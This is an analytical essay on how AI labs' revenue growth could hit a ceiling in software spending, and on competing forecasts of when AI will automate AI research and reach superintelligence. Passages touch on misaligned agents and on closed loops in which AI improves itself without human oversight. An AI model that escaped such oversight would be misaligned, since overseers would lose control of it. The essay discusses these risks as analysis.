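The same calculation works for a smaller market. Let R be a lab's current run-rate revenue, g the factor by which it grows each year, and W the most that customers would pay each year for AI that does software work. After t years, revenue is R × gᵗ. Setting this equal to W and solving for t gives the number of years left:

t = ln(W/R) / ln(g)

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $67.8 billion. If W is $1 trillion, W/R is 14.7. If revenue also triples every year, t is 2.69/1.10, or just under two and a half years, and Anthropic would reach the ceiling in early 2029.

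The $1 trillion is only an illustration. Estimates of the number of programmers depend on who counts as one, but if there are 30 million, $1 trillion is about $33,000 a year for each, or $2,800 a month. There is some evidence of what employers are willing to pay. According to Buntz, Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months and then capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month. Another R&D World headline gives early adopters' Claude Code bills as $252 a month per developer, according to Jellyfish, which analyses engineering teams' work.

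If all 30 million programmers spent up to Uber's cap, W would be $540 billion. If they all spent the Jellyfish figure, it would be $91 billion, only a third more than Anthropic's current revenue. The table gives the years left for these values of W and for smaller shares of the $1 trillion.

| Most that customers would pay in a year | Revenue grows 1.5× a year | Grows 2× | Grows 3× | Grows 4× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
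| $1 trillion | 6.6 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| $540 billion (every programmer at Uber's cap) | 5.1 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| $250 billion (a quarter of $1 trillion) | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| $91 billion (every programmer at $252 a month) | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

An error in W, the size of the market, has a fairly small effect on how long customers could pay for more computing power. If revenue triples every year, a market twice as large adds only about seven and a half months, and one ten times as large adds about two years. The growth rate matters more. Slower growth leaves more time, but only because the lab raises less money along the way.

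Several things could move W. Employers won't pay as much for an agent as for a programmer unless it does as much work, and competition between labs passes part of the gain to customers. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called Anthropic "extremely expensive" and said Microsoft aimed to reduce its payments to the company, eventually to nothing. In the other direction, an Nvidia executive said his team's computing costs were far higher than its staff costs. His team works on AI, so its computing needs are unusual, but its budget shows that spending on AI can exceed payroll. Cheaper software could also increase demand for it, as Douglas expects.

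The estimate also depends on which revenue R includes. Only part of Anthropic's revenue comes from software work. If coding revenue triples every year, it would reach $1 trillion in four years if it starts at 18% of the company's total, or in just under three years if it starts at 64%. But Anthropic shares the market with rivals. It and OpenAI together were earning $105 billion in August, and at the same growth rate their combined revenue would reach $1 trillion in about two years.

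These figures probably overstate how long fast growth can last, because revenue rarely keeps tripling every year right up to a limit. The customers who benefit most buy first, and the rest take longer to persuade. A lab might notice the slowdown when its revenue reached half of W, more than seven months before the calculated date.

Chips might run short at about the same time. Anthropic's computing bill is about $40 billion a year and growing fourfold annually. If it kept growing at that rate, it would reach $1 trillion in about 2.3 years. The world now spends roughly that much each year on building AI capacity, and Epoch AI judges that speeding up chip production much further would take dramatic economic changes. A lab could get around this for a while by taking chips from others, since Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power goes to uses other than frontier AI. Patel expects Anthropic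 and OpenAI to outbid everyone else because they earn more from each chip.

A lab that reached the ceiling would keep its software income, but that income would stop growing. If Anthropic and one rival split $540 billion a year equally and had 55% of it left for research, each could spend almost $150 billion a year on research. That is 7.6 times Anthropic's rate of research spending in the first half of 2026. If chip prices stayed the same and computing power for experiments rose in proportion to spending, the extra chips alone would make research about two and a half times as fast. After that, each lab could add chips only as fast as chip prices fell or it found customers outside software.

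## Two forecasts of what comes first: automated research or broad automation

A ceiling on software spending would matter a great deal if AI labs reached it while their research still depended on people, but little if AI were already doing that research. The AI Futures Project expects AI to take over research inside the labs first and most other office work soon afterwards. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that AI would have to become good at much other work before it could replace researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain necessary for both research and other work.

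### A model in three stages

The AI Futures Project is best known for AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over all coding at a leading lab and reaches superintelligence within the same year. In December 2025 the group released a model that simulates such a sequence many times under different assumptions. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides the sequence into three stages.

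In the first stage, AI takes over coding, until a lab would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This milestone is called the Automated Coder. In the second stage, AI acquires research taste, until it matches the taste of the best human researcher and the lab no longer needs human researchers. This milestone is called the Superhuman AI Researcher. In the third stage, AI improves itself until it exceeds the best people at virtually every cognitive task.

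The model treats coding and taste separately because a shortage of chips affects them differently. Suppose a lab has enough chips for 100 experiments a month. Once agents can write the code for all 100 in a day, cutting that to an hour gains the lab almost nothing. Better taste still helps because it makes each experiment more informative. Faster coding therefore matters less as the simulated lab approaches full automation, and most of the fastest simulations are fast because of better taste.

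Whether self-improvement speeds up or fades depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* uses r to describe the returns to research effort. Suppose AI does all the research and r is 1. Doubling efficiency again takes as much new effort as the lab has spent so far, but its chips now run twice as many AI researchers, so the next doubling takes as long as the last. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 89% as long as the one before; if r is 1.9, it takes 72% as long. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer and progress slows.

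The paper reports central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. But the calculation leaves out the chips that experiments need, and a chip shortage could still stop the acceleration.

### From coding uplift to a date

The group first forecast the Automated Coder's arrival from METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Nobody knows what time horizon would let an AI replace a lab's whole programming staff, and possibly no finite one would. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added two other methods in August, one based on coding uplift and one on revenue, and gave uplift the most weight.

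An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so their simple version tracks the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 and assumes that this excess doubles at regular intervals. If u is uplift now, A is uplift at the Automated Coder and d is the doubling time, the wait is

t = d × log₂[(A − 1)/(u − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives, and a doubling time of 5 months for the excess over 1. That excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. On this schedule uplift reaches 3 in January 2027, 5 in June, 9 in November, 17 in April 2028 and 20 in May 2028.

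The table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Wait from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Uplift of 32 at the Automated Coder | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 4.4 | 12 months | August 2027 |

The figure of 32 comes from the full model, and Lifland and his co-forecasters thought it was a little too high. Changing it matters least, since going from 20 to 32 takes less than one extra doubling. Present uplift matters much more. METR's second trial found an uplift of 1.2 for its returning developers, though METR thinks that was too low. The estimate of 4.4 comes from applying Kwa's correction for wordy code to Anthropic's eightfold rise, if the elasticity of substitution is 1. These estimates differ by a factor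 of less than four, and they move the date by about 20 months.

The doubling time is based on surveys of Anthropic's staff. In one, 30 of the heaviest Claude Code users gave a median uplift of 1.25 with the model available in September 2025. Seven months later, the average reported uplift with Mythos Preview was 4. The uplift above 1 had therefore grown from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was unusually far above the long-run trend in Anthropic's models. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to other researchers who thought growth was slower.

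They concede that employees probably exaggerate, but reply that this would change the doubling time only if the exaggeration were growing. That is true only if employees inflate the excess over 1 by a constant proportion. The developers in METR's first trial instead overestimated their whole speed. Dividing both of Anthropic's survey answers by the ratio from that trial lowers 4 to 2.7 and 1.25 to about 0.84. Staff would then have been slower with AI in 2025, leaving no excess from which to calculate a doubling time.

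### Revenue as a measure of ability

The overlap argument treats a lab's income as money for chips and staff, while the AI Futures Project uses it as a sign of how capable the lab's models are. It compares the annualised revenue of the leading model developer with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index has been rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters guess how much the leading lab would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder, then calculate when the index would reach the corresponding level.

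Suppose, for illustration, that the guess is $1 trillion a year. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $65 billion at the end of July 2026, so it would have to grow about 15-fold, which would take 14 months at the old rate of tenfold a year. The forecasters expected growth to slow to between five- and sevenfold a year. At sixfold, it would take 18 months, until early 2028. From July to October, Anthropic's run-rate grew at a pace of only 2.4-fold a year. If that continued, it would reach $1 trillion in September 2029.

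Revenue also depends on things that have little to do with ability. The group mentions the share of computing power that a lab devotes to customers and its profit margin on serving them. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed over the summer, partly because of price cuts, while METR found that the company's research had sped up, so the two indicators can diverge for at least a quarter.

Kokotajlo guessed the inputs for the time horizon, uplift and revenue methods without working out the answers, and was struck that all three gave him nearly the same date. This made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weak evidence, because one person made all the guesses and already had a general sense of when full automation would come. The group acknowledges that it may have unknowingly favoured its existing views, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift calculation before choosing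 his own inputs for that method.

### How the forecasts moved

The table gives each forecaster's median date for the Automated Coder.

| Update | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

Before December 2025, the group's model forecast a similar milestone for 2027 or 2028. The new model forecast it three to five years later, mostly because the group changed how it calculated the effect of partly automated research, and less because of new evidence about AI.

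In April, new evidence moved the dates earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that new models had continued the fast growth in METR's time horizons, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and he lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder from three-year tasks to one-year tasks, completed 80% of the time. If the doubling time stays at 4 months, that second change alone brings the date forward by 1.6 doublings, or about six months. The update also cited Claude Code's $2.5 billion run-rate as a sign that coding agents had become far more useful.

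In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace in the group's own scenario. By August they put it at 70% to 90%. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

August's dates had very wide ranges. Lifland gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. He had moved the model's dates later to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Halstead thought unreliable or misaligned agents might hold back coding automation even if their technical skill kept improving. All three were forecasting what would happen if progress went as fast as was technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown.

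The forecasts changed again less than three months later. METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported that METR thought Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this they estimated that AI alone had multiplied the pace by 1.7, which matches two to the power of 0.8. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

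Kokotajlo and the other forecasters now all thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. As recently as August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of one arriving before 2029. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

Several simple extrapolations supported the change. Extending the recent trend in research taste gave a Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027, and extending staff reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. The full model gave the earliest date. Lifland and his colleagues kept only the simulations in which AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026, and half of those had a Superhuman AI Researcher by February 2027. But almost none of the August simulations met this condition, so the result depends on a small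 set of unusual assumptions. The date moved later when the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

A speed-up of 1.7 in overall progress is a much bigger change than a researcher uplift of 1.7. With the exponent of 0.55 that Kwa and Greenblatt use, and with chips held fixed, it corresponds to an uplift of about 2.6, close to the 2.5 that Kwa estimated from Anthropic's code figures in July. Kokotajlo's August estimate, an uplift of 2 on coding alone, was much lower. So the November result was surprising partly because the group had read earlier evidence cautiously.

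Based on METR's assessment, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed its safety policy's threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Anthropic told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Others thought the group had moved too far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below half. He complained that attentive people should have changed their minds months earlier, without waiting for METR to confirm what the labs had been saying. Tadepalli, who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, thinks extra chips explain more than half of the acceleration. If AI accounts for at most half, it has multiplied the pace by no more than about 1.4, which corresponds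 to a researcher uplift of about 1.9.

### The case for broad automation first

Erdil and Barnett argue in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), an essay for Epoch AI, that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary work throughout the economy. They were answering the view, common among leaders of AI companies, that AI will change the world mainly by making discoveries.

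One argument for broad automation coming first is that research is a small part of the economy. The United States spends about 3.5% of its national income on research and development, while pay for work makes up more than half. An AI that could do a tenth of all paid work would do work worth more than 5% of national income, which is more than the country spends on all research. But research is worth more than it costs, because a discovery can raise output for decades. Erdil and Barnett reply that, in American productivity statistics, private research accounts for only a small part of past growth.

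The other part of the argument is that researchers do more than reason through hard problems. A biologist also plans over months, uses unfamiliar software, notices that a sample looks wrong, and persuades colleagues to share equipment. An AI would have to do all of this to replace her, and it could then also do much of the work of an accountant, a project manager or a customer service supervisor, whose jobs draw on many of the same skills. Erdil and Barnett therefore expect AI to have replaced a great many other workers by the time it can fully replace researchers.

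The argument is stronger for biology than for AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* gives several reasons to expect AI to automate its own research before most other work. Almost all of an AI researcher's work happens on a computer, and much of it produces a measurable result. Labs also have a strong competitive motive to automate their research, and they know their own work better than anyone else's. An accountant's job may need fewer skills than a researcher's, but no lab has millions of records of how accountants at a particular firm correct their mistakes.

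The argument also concerns full replacement, but a lab doesn't have to replace its researchers to speed up a great deal. On Kwa's estimate, an uplift of about 3.5 would double the pace of research, and a lab could reach that with people still making every important decision. So Erdil and Barnett could be right that AI will replace the last researchers later than most accountants, and AI progress could still accelerate long before it replaces either group.

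### Narayanan on AI that improves AI

Narayanan and Kapoor explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) why it was hard to find a middle ground between their view and AI 2027. Narayanan addressed self-improving AI more directly in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk at a leading AI conference in July. He said that their framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave self-improving AI as a possible cause of one. He took the possibility seriously, but said that nothing a company might achieve in its lab would suddenly put everyone out of work.

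In September he responded to a chart Anthropic had published of how much of its research AI was doing. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision had risen from 1% in March to 26% in August. If it kept rising at the same rate along an S-shaped curve, it would pass 95% in about February 2027, though two points are weak evidence for a curve. Lifland and his colleagues extrapolated from the same chart and forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in late 2027.

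Narayanan thinks the share could reach 100% without any sudden change. He distinguishes several steps that people often treat as one. A researcher may delegate a task to AI and still have to supervise it closely. AI may do the task alone without doing the whole process, or do the whole process without speeding up progress. Even if progress does speed up, it need not keep accelerating. He offers software engineering as a precedent. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers. They release software moderately faster, and it is unclear whether its users are better off.

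He expects something similar in research. Once people understand work well enough to specify it as a task, they can hand it to AI. They are left with the work between tasks, which is hard to write down. Suppose one agent tests a new training recipe, another tests a new set of practice problems, and the results seem to conflict. Both agents did what they were asked, but somebody still has to notice the conflict and decide whether it deserves a week of computing power.

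Narayanan also doubts that researchers who produce more will necessarily discover more. He says that, by most measures, science as a whole has been slowing down while individual scientists have become more productive. AI could make this worse, because researchers who consult similar models will tend to have similar ideas. He sets aside his own group's evidence that agents lack judgment in open-ended research, because he thinks AI may soon overcome those weaknesses.

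But he also calls the human bottleneck essential for keeping control of AI, and wants regulators to focus on closed loops in which AI improves itself without people. This implies that a lab could, at least in principle, remove the bottleneck if nobody stopped it. His prediction that people will remain necessary therefore combines a forecast about what AI can't do with a hope that labs will choose to limit what they let it do.

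Narayanan thinks even a lab that fully automated its AI research would face outside limits, such as the time other organisations need to change. He and the AI Futures Project disagree less on this point than they seem to, because slow change elsewhere would delay the effects of a Superhuman AI Researcher on hospitals and schools but wouldn't prevent a lab from building one.

### Skills, computing power and income

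Erdil and Barnett's view and Narayanan's are both alternatives to the AI Futures Project's, but they conflict with each other. Erdil and Barnett expect large economic effects from AI doing ordinary work, while Narayanan expects those effects to take decades. If Erdil and Barnett are right about skills and Narayanan is right about adoption, AI would be able to do many office jobs years before most offices used it. The labs would use it at once, so research would speed up first, even though AI had become able to do other jobs at the same time.

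The forecasters differ over how many skills research needs. The AI Futures Project's model reduces research to coding and taste. TasteVal's results fit this simplification, but the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed without a score to guide them. If better taste brings the ability to work without a score, the model is about right. If that ability is a separate skill that AI can learn only from long experience of varied work, Erdil and Barnett's forecast that broad automation comes first becomes more likely.

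Once AI takes over research, its other skills matter again. The model uses what its designers call a very rough translation to get from superhuman research to superhuman ability at everything else. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's assessment is no evidence about this step. An automated researcher might be unable to make AI good at law or nursing without data from lawyers and nurses, and those professionals would have to use AI before the labs could collect it. If so, the labs could automate their research early and then have to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt AI.

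The two forecasts also differ over computing power. The AI Futures Project does not deny that chips limit research, but its model assumes that better research taste can make up for the shortage. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, sees the central question as whether the loop from better AI to more research and back to better AI can accelerate while the number of chips stays fixed. He took METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate to superintelligence. Data on how Anthropic divided its chips over the past year would help show how much of its speed-up came from buying more of them.

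The overlap argument depends most directly on income, which the model leaves out. The forecasters supply the growth of computing power as a series of numbers, so the simulated lab's supply of chips would keep growing even if customers stopped paying. By August they had not updated the series since the previous December, and Halstead thought investment would be higher than it assumed.

How much this omission matters depends on when a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives. If it arrives in 2027, a lab needs coding customers and willing investors for only another year or so, and Anthropic already has enough of both. If it arrives in the late 2030s, well within the range of Lifland's August forecast, software spending will probably have reached its ceiling years earlier. To keep adding chips quickly, the lab would then need customers in other industries, and Erdil and Barnett's broad automation would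 have to come first to pay for the research.

### What 2026 has shown so far

AI 2027 titled its section on early 2026 "Coding Automation", and coding agents did become useful and popular that winter. Its section on the middle of the year was much less accurate. It predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects and give priority to obtaining computing power, which does not appear to have happened. The group's least accurate forecast was of public attention to AI. The scenario's forecast of the speed of AI progress was somewhat too fast, the December model's was too slow, and the August model's was so slow that it made the November estimate look nearly impossible.

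Anthropic's customers pay for ordinary work, chiefly programming, as Erdil and Barnett would expect. But so far, automation of research at Anthropic has moved well ahead of automation of office work among its customers, which is less favourable to their forecast. By August, AI was completing 26% of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision, while the company's Enterprise users who didn't code were spending less than $75 a month each. However, the 26% is Anthropic's own measure, and the low spending could mean that offices have not yet learned to use what AI can already do.

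Narayanan's prediction about programmers has held up well. Anthropic still employs many engineers even though Claude writes about 90% of its code. He also doubted that automating tasks would speed up progress, but METR estimates that AI progress at Anthropic is running at about twice its old rate. Even Tadepalli attributes some of that increase to AI. A one-off gain of that size would be consistent with Narayanan's position, but the position would be hard to maintain if the pace kept rising while Anthropic's chip supply grew no faster than before.

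Some of these predictions can be tested soon. If no lab has a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027, the AI Futures Project will have forecast too early, as it did in its original scenario. If the supervised share of Anthropic's research approaches 100% but its models keep improving at the present rate, Narayanan will have been right that automating the tasks is not enough.
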